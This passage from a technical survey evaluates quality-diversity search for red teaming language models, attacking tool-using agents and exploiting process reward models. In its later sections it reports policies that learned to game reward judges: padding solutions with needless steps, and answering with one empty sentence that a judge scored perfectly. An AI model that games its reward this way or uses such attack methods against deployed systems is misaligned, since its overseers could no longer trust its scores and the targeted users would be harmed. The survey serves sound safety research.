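| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

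Most of the images were unrecognizable to people. For comparison, the photograph classifier's median confidence on correctly classified real photographs was 86.7 percent. Pixels and patterns gave very different results with the same archive and classifier, so a weak elite can result from how the search generates candidates.

High confidence was not always a mistake, because some images, including the ones for strawberry and ski mask, resembled their class once the viewer knew the label.

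Nguyen and colleagues report that they got the same results without the archive, by evolving images for one class at a time, and that they chose MAP-Elites because it needed less computation. They don't give the data for this comparison. Gradient ascent, which follows the direction in which the confidence rises fastest, also reached 99.99 percent confidence, with images that looked different from the evolved ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learned evaluators have many kinds of failure, but not that an archive is needed to find them.

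Some of the images also fooled other classifiers. Two photograph classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64 percent of the images, but both were over 99 percent confident on only 6 percent. Averaging the confidence of three different networks didn't prevent the attack. After 4,000 generations, the three networks' average confidence was at least 90 percent on the search's images for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

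Nguyen and colleagues then tried to repair the classifiers by adding the images to the training data as a new class. For digits, they trained 15 networks in turn, each with the images that had fooled the earlier ones. By the end, these images made up about a quarter of the training data, but the median confidence of newly evolved images was still 99.15 percent. For photographs, a single round with 9,000 images cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. The repair worked only when the new class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class.

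The repaired photograph classifier had partly learned to spot the generator's style. It assigned 45 of 70 pattern images from an unrelated website to the new class, although people had bred those images to be recognizable. A judge retrained on exploits could learn to reject the style of the model that wrote them, even in good answers. The photograph test used the same generator before and after the repair, so the lower confidence doesn't show that the classifier would resist other kinds of fooling images.

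### Programs that evolve against each other

Repairing a judge changes the search's target, and a search that keeps facing new opponents may behave differently from one with a fixed target. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors. MAP-Elites sorted them by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and scored them by how long they survived and how many opponents they outlasted.

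In the first experiment, the search evolved a warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 iterations per opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 percent of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 percent on average. Sets of eight warriors sampled from the language model together beat 22.1 percent. Comparing the sampled sets with the evolved warriors provides little evidence about the value of the archive, because the evolutionary search had a far larger budget.

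The second experiment ran in rounds, and in the full version each new warrior had to beat the winners of all earlier rounds. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the winners gradually did better against human warriors they had never met. Winners from different runs also came to succeed and fail against more of the same human warriors, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. If a search for exploits converged even this weakly, repeated runs would find exploits that overlap more than their wording suggests.

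When warriors faced only the previous round's winner, the search often produced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Facing the winners of up to ten earlier rounds cut the number of these cycles by 77 percent. Similarly, a developer who tests a repaired judge only on the latest exploits could let an old weakness return.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the grid with a single cell, and the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. This suggests that stepping stones also matter when a language model makes the changes. But a single cell holds only one candidate, so part of the grid's benefit may come from keeping any population, diverse or not. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both algorithms room for the same number of candidates.

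*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether using several language models would fill more of the map. One condition ran a single model for 250 iterations per round. The other two split almost the same number of calls among four searches that exchanged their winners after each round. One of these used four copies of one model, and the other used four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results for these two conditions combine the four final archives.

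| Condition | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work between copies of one model didn't increase coverage, so the gain probably came from the differences between models. Winners from another search landed in an empty cell 42 to 48 percent of the time when the searches used different models, and 9 to 35 percent of the time when they used copies.

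The QD-scores are less convincing. A warrior's score depends on its opponents, and the combined searches accumulate more opponents. The paper is also inconsistent, since one caption reports the highest final QD-score for the copies. Each condition had only a few runs, and the game may not resemble fooling a judge. Still, using several models to rewrite candidates is easy and could produce edits that a single model never proposes.

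### What carries over to judges

A tester can check whether the stepping-stone argument holds for feedback judges by running two searches with the same rewriting model, reference check and query budget. One would keep an archive, and the other an equally large population of top scorers. If the archive repeatedly finds exploits that the population misses, and those exploits have ancestors in other cells, then weak exploits are leading to strong ones. A third search that asks directly for candidates in each cell would show whether ancestry is needed.

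These experiments also support the hope that a search can find exploits nobody listed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues were trying to evolve recognizable images, and the fooling images surprised them. Those images could appear because the generator could draw almost anything, which a search limited to a fixed list of edits cannot do.

Bossek and Sudholt can bound the time to fill a map because someone has defined every cell and mutation can reach every string. That assurance of completeness does not carry over to judges, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a judge can fail. A full map can still leave out whole kinds of failure. On the digit classifier, the pixel search and the pattern search each filled all ten cells with images that the classifier accepted at 99.99 percent confidence. The pixel images looked like static and the pattern images were made of strokes and bars, so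 either archive alone would have shown complete exploit coverage while missing the other kind of image.

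## What quality-diversity red teaming of language models has found

Researchers have mostly used quality-diversity search on language models for red teaming, which means finding prompts that make a model misbehave. In these searches, each candidate is a prompt, its quality depends on how harmful the model's response is, and an AI judge serves only as the reference check. The studies are still relevant to testing judges because they provide most of the evidence on whether searching with an archive finds more kinds of failure than simpler methods do.

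### Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, was the first quality-diversity search for attacks on language models. Its archive has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling, which gives 100 cells. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The search picks a random elite as the parent and then picks a target cell, favouring cells whose current elite is weak.
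2. A language model (Llama 2 70B) rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the target cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording overlaps too much with the parent's.
4. The model under attack responds to the new prompt. A judge compares this response with the response to the cell's current elite, and the prompt that drew the more harmful response keeps the cell.

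Standard MAP-Elites generates a candidate, then measures which cell it belongs to. Choosing the cell in advance removes the need for a classifier, which could mislabel prompts, and keeps the rewriting model from missing whole categories. But the search never checks whether a new prompt fits its cell. If the rewriting model doesn't follow the requested style, the archive still stores the prompt under that style.

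After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92 percent of the stored prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each run generated at least 16 candidate prompts per iteration, or at least 32,000 in total, and typically took about two days on a large GPU cluster.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. One reduced version generated every prompt from scratch for its cell, and another varied each elite only within its own cell. Both had lower success rates than the full search. The first comparison matters more because generating prompts from scratch is close to plain enumeration, where a tester asks for an attack of each type and keeps the best.

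The paper gives numbers for a similar comparison on trivia questions, where the search looked for questions that a small model answered wrongly and a larger one answered better. The full search filled 97 percent of a grid of topics, question words and lengths, with an average quality of 0.91. A version that wrote questions from scratch, without an archive, filled 90 percent with an average quality of 0.79. It mostly missed short questions.

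The filter in step 3 was needed to keep the prompts diverse. Removing it raised the success rate from 92 to 99 percent, but also raised Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap in the prompts' wording, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search could reuse the same effective prompts in many cells, and did, because one prompt can fit several categories. An archive can have 100 full cells and almost no failed attacks, yet consist of variations on a few prompts. A search for judge exploits could have the same problem if one phrase fooled the judge regardless of the type of error it accompanied.

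Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, a single-objective attack that works by iterative rewriting. They used the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark and gave both methods the same rewriting model. Llama Guard classified 66 Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, covering 41 requests, and 14 PAIR prompts, covering 11. The benchmark's own classifier counted only eight from Rainbow Teaming and one from PAIR. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but its count of successful prompts was about eight times higher under Llama Guard.

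To see whether the archives could help repair a model, researchers trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from twelve of them. On 300 prompts from three other archives, the attack success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point. But a new search against the repaired model reached a success rate of 39 percent. This is the better estimate of the remaining weakness, because the new search could adapt to the repair, whereas the 300 test prompts came from the same kind of search against the same unrepaired model as the training prompts and so probably resembled them.

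### More elites per cell and trained attackers

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one elite per cell. The search keeps a prompt whenever a safety classifier puts the probability that the response is unsafe above 0.6. Because each prompt gets its own score, the search can evaluate up to 20 rewrites at once without comparing them with the existing elites.

After 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, Dang and colleagues' archive held about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming can't store more than 100, so the hundredfold difference overstates the improvement. When Dang and colleagues took only the best prompt from each cell, the prompts for this model were as varied in wording as Rainbow Teaming's, and both sets had a diversity score of 0.84.

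Their method's best prompts also succeeded much more often, 66 to 97 percent of the time across four models and six sets of starting prompts, against 3 to 64 percent for Rainbow Teaming. Part of this gap may come from the judge, since the search used a small version of Llama Guard 3 to score prompts and a larger version of the same classifier evaluated the results. Samvelyan and colleagues had already found that a search guided by Llama Guard's scores scored better with Llama Guard as the evaluator than with GPT-4.

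*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains attacking models instead of evolving individual prompts. It has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Four small attackers, all copies of GPT-2, each take responsibility for some of the styles. At each step, an attacker receives a risk category $c$ and a style $s$ and writes a prompt $x$ for that cell. Its reward is

$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y)\big]$$

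Here $y$ is the target model's response and $r(x,y)$ is the judge's harm score. The other two factors are the probabilities that the response belongs to the requested category and that the prompt has the requested style. A prompt with a harm score of 0.9, a category probability of 0.8 and a style probability of 0.5 gets $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. An attacker therefore gains little from using the same trick in every cell, as long as the models that assign the labels recognize the trick. The method also stores past prompts in an archive with several places per cell and reuses them for training.

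The paper compares this with two other ways of training an attacker. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method with no reward for diversity. GFlowNets train the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a slightly weaker attack is almost as likely as the best one. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, and its last column is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

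| Method | Coverage | QD-score | Average harm per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| Attacker told which cell to aim for, without reinforcement learning | 75% | 64.0 | 0.55 |
| Full method | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

The full method's attacks are no more harmful per cell than those of the other two reinforcement learning methods, but its QD-score is higher because it fills more cells. It filled 98 percent of cells on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, while GFlowNets filled 75 and 80 percent.

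The fourth row suggests that naming the target cell accounts for a good part of the coverage. An attacker that had learned only from examples to aim for a named cell filled as many cells as GFlowNets did after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacks stronger. The Rainbow Teaming row is a poor comparison because that search started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers learned from a set that PAIR had already strengthened.

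### Rewarding diversity during training

The main alternative to building an archive is to train a single attacker with a modified reward. As Tava describes, curiosity-driven red teaming adds a reward for novelty to the usual reward for success, and a method by Beutel and colleagues rewards attacks that differ from earlier ones. These methods need a way to measure the distance between two attacks, but they don't require dividing attacks into cells. They produce a trained attacker that can keep generating new prompts, whereas an archive is a fixed set of examples.

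The two rewards are hard to balance. Too large a reward for novelty lets the attacker score well with strange prompts that don't work, while too small a reward leaves it narrowing to a few kinds of attack, as usual. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate from 34 to 85 percent on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21 to 29 percent on unfamiliar ones. The diversity reward could raise the success rate on unfamiliar goals, but it helped some runs and ruined others.

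In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the diversity reward only to attacks that already exceed a threshold of effectiveness, so the attacker isn't rewarded for novel attacks that don't work. The attacker converses with the target model over several turns. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 98.8 percent of the requests. Its diversity score was the highest of the methods compared, and 2.1 times that of the most successful rival attack. The threshold serves the same purpose as the first factor in Shihab and Afrin's exploit gain, which is zero for anything that isn't a real failure.

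This result makes it harder to argue that only an archive can prevent narrowing. A single attacker with a well-designed reward can be both varied and successful, at least by the diversity measure that Song and colleagues chose, though training one requires many queries. Tava also mentions a finding that reasoning models trained on checkable answers do better than their base models when given few attempts, but that the base models solve more problems when given many. An untrained model might similarly produce kinds of attack that a trained one has stopped producing, if the tester can make many attempts.

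### Maps of newer models

Four studies from 2026 apply MAP-Elites to more recent models, including GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are no longer among the strongest models, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparisons between methods may still hold.

Munshi and colleagues gave their search and each rival method 15,000 queries per model, and compared all the methods on the 625-cell grid of indirectness and claimed authority. Besides PAIR and random sampling, they tested TAP, which explores a tree of possible rewrites and prunes the weak branches. In the table, the first number is coverage and the second is the number of cells with a harm score above 0.5.

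| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 5%, 30 | 1%, 3 | 9%, 0 |
| TAP | 42%, 255 | 26%, 68 | 30%, 0 |
| PAIR | 61%, 291 | 63%, 73 | 59%, 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63%, 370 | 36%, 146 | 72%, 0 |

On Llama-3-8B, PAIR covered almost as much of the grid as MAP-Elites, and on GPT-OSS-20B it covered far more. But MAP-Elites found more failing cells on both models, 27 percent more on Llama-3-8B and twice as many on GPT-OSS-20B. The paper also tested the gradient attack GCG, but the figures it reports for GCG can't be right, because they show 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B and only 7 percent coverage, which is 45 cells.

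GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage of the three models, although the search found no failures in it. It also had a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B (213 against 166), because hundreds of cells with scores just below 0.5 add up to a large total. None of its responses scored above 0.50. The scoring settings give equal weight to the two judges' votes and to their average probability, so 0.50 may be the highest score available when both judges vote that a response is safe. For a search of this kind, visit coverage and QD-score are poor measures of how unsafe a model is, and the number of failing cells is a better one.

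The percentage of filled cells that contain failures can also mislead. Munshi and colleagues placed a defence in front of Llama-3-8B that rewrote incoming prompts according to a set of principles. Coverage fell from 63 to 19 percent, and only 27 percent of the cells that originally contained failures still did, while the rest were now safe or empty. But 91.5 percent of the cells the search still filled contained failures, compared with 93.9 percent without the defence, and Munshi and colleagues take this as evidence that such defences can't remove failures.

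*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used MAP-Elites to compare four generations of Google's Gemma models, from 7 to 31 billion parameters. Each run evaluated about 10,000 prompts and sorted them by strategy, encoding and type of harm. The share of stored prompts that succeeded was 21 percent for Gemma 1, 19 for Gemma 2, 34 for Gemma 3 and 12 for Gemma 4, so safety seems to have worsened in the third generation before improving. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with only three runs per model, no difference could have reached statistical significance.

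Even without any search, the original 400 harmful requests succeeded most often on Gemma 3, at 11 percent against about 5 percent for the others, so a plain benchmark would also have identified it as the weakest model. The search added information about the types of harm. Cybercrime was the most successful category on the first three generations but almost disappeared on Gemma 4, where misinformation prompts still succeeded about half the time.

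Mitra's other study, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), evolved attack strategies instead of wording. Each candidate combines one or two of six strategies with one of six encodings, and a template turns the combination into a prompt. The grid's three dimensions are strategy, encoding and prompt length. The targets were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The search filled 36 of 216 cells, or 17 percent, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations.

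This study did not compare its search with any other method, though enumeration was an obvious choice. A run of 30 generations with 30 candidates each makes 900 queries, enough to try every combination of main strategy and encoding 25 times. The search also stalled on Claude, because its responses were all ambiguous and got the same middling score, so no candidate looked better than any other. The same would happen with a judge that gives every altered answer the same score.

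### Attacks on agents

*T-MAP* (2026) searches for prompts that make an agent carry out harmful actions with tools. It has the cleanest comparison of search methods. The main target was GPT-5-Mini, with access to one of five sets of tools (running code, Slack, Gmail, a web browser or a file system). The archive has eight risk categories and eight attack styles. A judge rates each attempt as refused, failed with an error, partly completed or fully completed.

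The full method adds two sources of information to the archive. A model analyses why the parent prompt succeeded and why the target cell's current prompt failed, and a record of tool calls tracks which sequences of actions tend to work. The paper compares the full method with four simpler ones. The first writes one prompt per cell, and the other three have the full method's budget of 300 prompts per set of tools.

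| Method | Cells with a completed attack | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated new prompts for each cell | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Rewriting within a cell, with feedback | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Archive with parents from other cells | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| Full method | 57.8% | 21.8 |

The fourth row is a version of Rainbow Teaming, and comparing it with the second row shows how much the archive helps. Both methods had 300 prompts and neither analysed earlier attempts, but the one that could borrow from other cells completed attacks in three times as many cells. The benefit varied a lot between sets of tools. Borrowing raised the share of cells with completed attacks from 1.6 to 48 percent when the agent could run code, but made no difference with the web browser. For the browser and Gmail, rewriting within a cell worked better than borrowing.

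The last column counts distinct sequences of tool calls, which is useful because the grid doesn't define this measure. An attacker could fill many cells by repeating the same harmful action in different styles, and the count would reveal this. By this measure, borrowing from other cells found about twice as many different attacks as repeated requests did, but the wording of its prompts was more repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 0.45 against 0.32. The full method did better on both measures.

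### Whether the comparisons are fair

The table summarizes how each study measured its results. A budget counts the prompts or iterations in one run.

| Study | Budget | Rival methods | Measure of coverage | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 2,000 iterations of at least 16 prompts | Writing from scratch, varying within cells, PAIR | Share of 100 stored prompts that succeed | Llama 2 70B in the search, GPT-4 and Llama Guard afterwards |
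| Dang and colleagues | 1,000 iterations of up to 20 prompts | Rainbow Teaming, nine other attacks in a separate test | Number of stored prompts, overlap in wording | Two sizes of Llama Guard 3 |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 5,000 training steps | REINFORCE, GFlowNets, two archive methods | Share of 154 cells filled | Llama Guard 3 for harm, GPT-4.1 for style |
| Munshi and colleagues | 15,000 queries | Random sampling, GCG, TAP, PAIR | Share of 625 cells filled, number that fail | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
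| Mitra, Gemma models | About 10,000 prompts | 400 unaltered requests | Share of stored prompts that succeed | Llama 3.1 8B, with a 70B model checking a sample |
| Mitra, attack strategies | Up to 900 prompts | None | Share of 216 cells filled | A list of refusal phrases |
| *T-MAP* | 300 prompts | Four simpler methods | Share of 64 cells with a completed attack, distinct tool sequences | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

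Only some of these comparisons use equal budgets. Munshi and colleagues gave every method the same number of queries. *T-MAP* gave its iterative methods the same number of attack prompts, but the full T-MAP method makes extra calls to other models. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* gave the trained attackers the same number of evaluations and training steps.

Dang and colleagues gave each method the same number of iterations, but this comparison is less meaningful when one iteration can test up to 20 prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, their search took 8.4 hours and Rainbow Teaming took 1.2. In a separate test on twelve models, their method's average success rate was 81 percent, against 77 percent for the best rival. But for the ten open models, they took the rivals' figures from earlier papers instead of running the attacks. They did run the best rival on GPT-4.1 Nano, where it succeeded on 20.5 percent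 of requests and their method on 6 percent.

Another problem is that most studies measure coverage on the grid that their own method was designed to fill. In Munshi and colleagues' search, half of the variations deliberately move a prompt along one of the grid's two dimensions. PAIR aims only to make the response more harmful, so it covers the grid incidentally, yet it still covered more than MAP-Elites on GPT-OSS-20B. Similarly, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* rewards its attackers for matching the categories and styles that define coverage, while GFlowNets don't use them.

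That paper checked whether its method's lead depended on the model that labelled the styles. When a different model relabelled all the prompts, the QD-score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 102 to 96 for the full method and from 80 to 72 for GFlowNets. The full method stayed ahead, so its lead doesn't come from one labeller's mistakes. But the second model used the same eleven styles, so the test can't show whether the method finds more kinds of attack outside that list.

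Measures that no method optimizes would be fairer. Distinct tool sequences are one example. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses another: it trains a model to refuse one method's attacks, then tests the model with another method's. If training on the first set of attacks protects against the second but not the reverse, the first set covers more. This test needs no grid, so it would also allow a fair comparison with methods that have no fixed cells, such as ToxSearch-S or the one in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), which groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

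Errors by the judge are the most serious problem, and the Gemma study shows how large they can be. Its first version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. The second version, from November 2026, also required the judge to label the response harmful, and the success rate against Gemma 3 fell from 69 to 34 percent. The old criterion overstated the success of attacks reused on another model generation by a factor of 6 to 16, because the models often answered these prompts with harmless text.

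Even the corrected rates depend on a small judge. A larger model reviewed 46 of the responses that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed about 34 of them. Across the whole sample of 52, the two models agreed about harm only slightly more often than expected by chance. The sample consisted of the highest-scoring attacks, so it shows how reliable the judge is where the search relies on it most.

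In other studies, automatic scoring agreed with human judgment to varying degrees. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that draw out help with cyberattacks, their automatic judge counted every stored prompt as a success, while human experts confirmed 80 to 94 percent. In the study of attack strategies, Mitra read 50 responses and estimated that the list of refusal phrases misclassified about 12 percent. These were mainly ambiguous answers scored as refusals, so the count of successes may be too low. Four people rated samples of the attempts on agents, and their ratings correlated well with the judge's (0.83). Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that their two judges still need checking against people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges were close to guessing on some attack outputs, so the failing cells that Munshi and colleagues report should be treated as provisional.

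### What remains after these checks

The best-supported finding is that adapting attacks from other cells helps. In *T-MAP*, this beat repeated requests at the same number of prompts, with a judge whose ratings people had checked and on a measure outside the grid. Rainbow Teaming's comparison with writing attacks from scratch also supports the finding. An archive can therefore be more useful than asking a language model for an attack of each type, at least when the attacks are hard to produce. With the web browser, adapting attacks from other cells was no better than asking again.

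The advantage of quality-diversity search over a good single-objective attack is less certain. Only Munshi and colleagues compare the two with equal queries, testing MAP-Elites against PAIR. MAP-Elites found more failing cells but did not consistently cover more of the grid. The count of failing cells depends on a grid that favours MAP-Elites and on judges that nobody has checked against human judgement, so the results are consistent with a modest advantage or none. No study here compares an archive with a thresholded diversity reward like the one in *CoFiBreak*, which may be a stronger baseline than PAIR.

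Searches against judges of mathematical reasoning can avoid some of these weaknesses, because a program can confirm each exploit. The main uncertainty is then whether exploits in different cells of the grid really differ.

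## Quality-diversity search on process reward models

Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to attack process reward models and confirmed each exploit with a program. They also compared MAP-Elites with simpler searches that called the judge equally often, so their study is the most direct test of the method on a judge.

### The experiment

The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open model from Alibaba that gives each step of a math solution a probability of being correct. Shihab and Afrin combined these probabilities into one score per solution, either by averaging them (mean pooling) or by taking the lowest (minimum pooling). They ran a separate search for each pooling method.

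The searches started from correct GSM8K solutions with at least two steps. Of 120 sampled solutions, 107 passed the answer check. They came from the benchmark's training set, which the judge may have been trained on, so the results may not hold for unfamiliar problems.

The grid crossed the five families of edits with five magnitudes, and each search had 45 judge calls per problem. The magnitude was the number of added checking steps for padding and the size of the numerical error for an overwritten answer. The search applied every new edit to the original solution, so the edit inherited a grid position from its parent but none of the parent's text.

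If the program couldn't extract an answer from the edited solution, the edit counted as a failed attempt. Shihab and Afrin searched each problem separately and then merged the results into one map, so a cell counts towards exploit coverage if an edit in it fooled the judge on at least one problem.

### What the search found

| Judge and problems | Problems attacked | Exploits, mean pooling | Exploits, minimum pooling | Exploit coverage, mean pooling | Largest gain, mean pooling |
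|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 107 | 44 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.294 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 82 | 41 | 19 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow, GSM8K | 107 | 645 | 675 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

On GSM8K, the Qwen judge with mean pooling overrated 44 of the 4,815 edits, and these exploits filled ten of the 25 cells. With minimum pooling, the same number of attempts produced one exploit. An earlier run on 67 problems produced 16 exploits under mean pooling and none under minimum pooling.

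Several of the 44 exploits were variations on the same problem. The search fooled the judge on 18 of the 107 problems, or 16.8 percent, with an interval of 10.3 to 24.3 percent. Many of the gains were small. The gain was above 0.01 on 15.0 percent of problems, above 0.05 on 8.4 percent, and above 0.1 on 3.7 percent. Only three problems had a gain above 0.2. A small gain could still decide between two solutions with almost equal scores, but it wouldn't lift a wrong solution past one with a much higher score.

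On MATH-500, a set of harder, competition-style problems, the search fooled the judge on 23.2 percent of problems under mean pooling, with an interval of 14.6 to 32.9 percent. Here, minimum pooling reduced the size of the exploits much more than their number. It still allowed 19 exploits, but the largest gain was only 0.020.

The RLHFlow judge, which is based on Llama 3.1, had exploits in every cell, but all were tiny. With a threshold of 0.01, its coverage would fall from 100 percent to zero. This doesn't necessarily make it robust, because a judge that barely distinguishes right from wrong solutions may also barely react to padding. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found a correlation of only 0.10 between an RLHFlow model's scores and the correctness of solutions, compared with 0.43 for the Qwen judge.

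Shihab and Afrin then tested each judge on the exploits found for the other. All of the Qwen exploits also raised the RLHFlow score, and 93 percent of the RLHFlow exploits raised the Qwen score. Any increase counted, however small, so the 100 percent figure means little, because many edits raise the RLHFlow score slightly. The 93 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the search results. If it covers all 645 RLHFlow exploits, about 600 edits from this grid raise the Qwen score, yet the search on Qwen found only 44. The figure may describe a smaller sample, and it is weak evidence that the two judges share a serious weakness.

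The excluded run, in which the program recorded a zero for every step, was on a Skywork judge. Those zeros could have been misleading, because a study that read Skywork's scores correctly was able to inflate them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to optimize a string of 100 tokens and appended it to flawed solutions. On eight problems not used in the optimization, the average score from the smallest Skywork judge rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The average from the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.32 to 0.38.

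### Why padding raises the score

Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and an edit appends $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$. The mean then changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

so it rises whenever the added steps score better than the existing average. For example, four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.75. Four more steps at 0.95 raise the mean by $\frac{4}{8}(0.95-0.75)=0.10$, to 0.85. The minimum stays at 0.6, because adding numbers to a list can't raise its lowest value.

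An exploit must also contain a wrong answer, which the judge may notice. Suppose the wrong answer lowers the last step's score from 0.6 to 0.2. The mean falls to 0.65 without padding, but with the four added steps it is 0.80, still higher than the correct solution's 0.75. Two added steps would cancel the penalty, and a third would make the edit an exploit. The minimum step score falls to 0.2 regardless of padding.

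The formula also limits how much padding can raise a score. Step scores can't exceed 1, so a solution that already averages 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. The largest gain on GSM8K was 0.294, so the judge must have scored that correct solution at 0.706 or lower before padding. Padding may therefore raise scores most on problems where the judge initially scored a correct solution too low.

Minimum pooling only prevents appended text from raising the score. An edit can still raise the minimum by rewriting the lowest-scoring step, and a judge can still give high scores to every step of a wrong solution.

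Shihab and Afrin found deceptive wording to be unnecessary in a control that used five plainer edits. Three corrupted the reasoning by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two padded it with empty filler or a restatement of the goal. All five also made the answer wrong by adding 2 to the final number. Under mean pooling, the search found 47 exploits, all from the two padding edits, so an exploit only needs added steps that score well.

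The ten filled cells therefore probably don't represent ten separate weaknesses. When Shihab and Afrin later searched half of the problems again, all 20 exploits came from the family that adds checking steps. That family has only five cells, so the ten cells filled in the full run must include at least one other family. But most of the families can add text, so diluting the average can fill cells in different families. A developer who read the map as a list of separate defects might retrain the judge against confident conclusions, authoritative language and repetition, when changing the pooling rule would remove most of the problem.

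### Other pooling rules and their exploits

Mean pooling is an unusual choice for this judge. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who built it, multiply its step scores to choose between solutions (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). They recommend the product or the minimum for judges trained on labels that mark whether each step is correct. Padding can't raise a product of probabilities, and in the example above, the four added steps would lower it from 0.30 to 0.25. The 44 exploits therefore come from using the judge in a way its developers did not recommend.

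The best rule for combining step scores depends on the process reward model. Some models learn from estimates of how often a language model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. For these, Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked better than using the product or minimum of the step scores.

Averages do appear in training, where a policy can learn to pad its solutions without an attacker. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested several ways of turning a process reward model's verdicts into a training reward, and the pooling rule determined which exploit the policy found. One rule gave 40 percent of the weight to the average correctness of the steps, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many unnecessary steps. Another divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to write the whole solution as a single step.

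In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared training on the sum of the step scores with training on the minimum. With the sum, training collapsed after about 25 updates. The judge scored planning remarks highly, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates, and average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3 percent. But around update 270 the policy began to exploit the minimum too, by giving irrelevant or empty replies. The judge's score for a step does not depend on whether more steps follow, so a harmless remark scores well even if it is the entire answer.

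Tiwari and colleagues found the same weakness in the Qwen judge with minimum pooling. Their optimized tokens failed to raise its score on new problems, but they then trained a small language model with the judge's score as its only reward. Within 100 updates, the model was answering every problem with one sentence that promised a solution, and the judge gave it a perfect score. That score is stronger evidence than the model's zero accuracy, because the answer contained no mathematics and the model could hardly have solved these competition problems anyway.

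The MAP-Elites search could not have found this failure, even with more judge calls, because none of the grid's five edit families deletes the solution, and the answer check would have counted an answer with no final number as a failed attempt. The search found only one exploit under minimum pooling on GSM8K, so the map looked almost clean.

### Fixed tests without a search

*EST-PRM* tests process reward models without search. It takes 4,687 solutions, about half of them deliberately corrupted, and makes three kinds of changes: adding redundant steps, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding confident words. These changes are meant to preserve the final answer, so the score should not change. Human annotators checked a sample of 500 and judged 11.3 percent of the reordered solutions invalid, compared with 3.6 percent of those with added steps.

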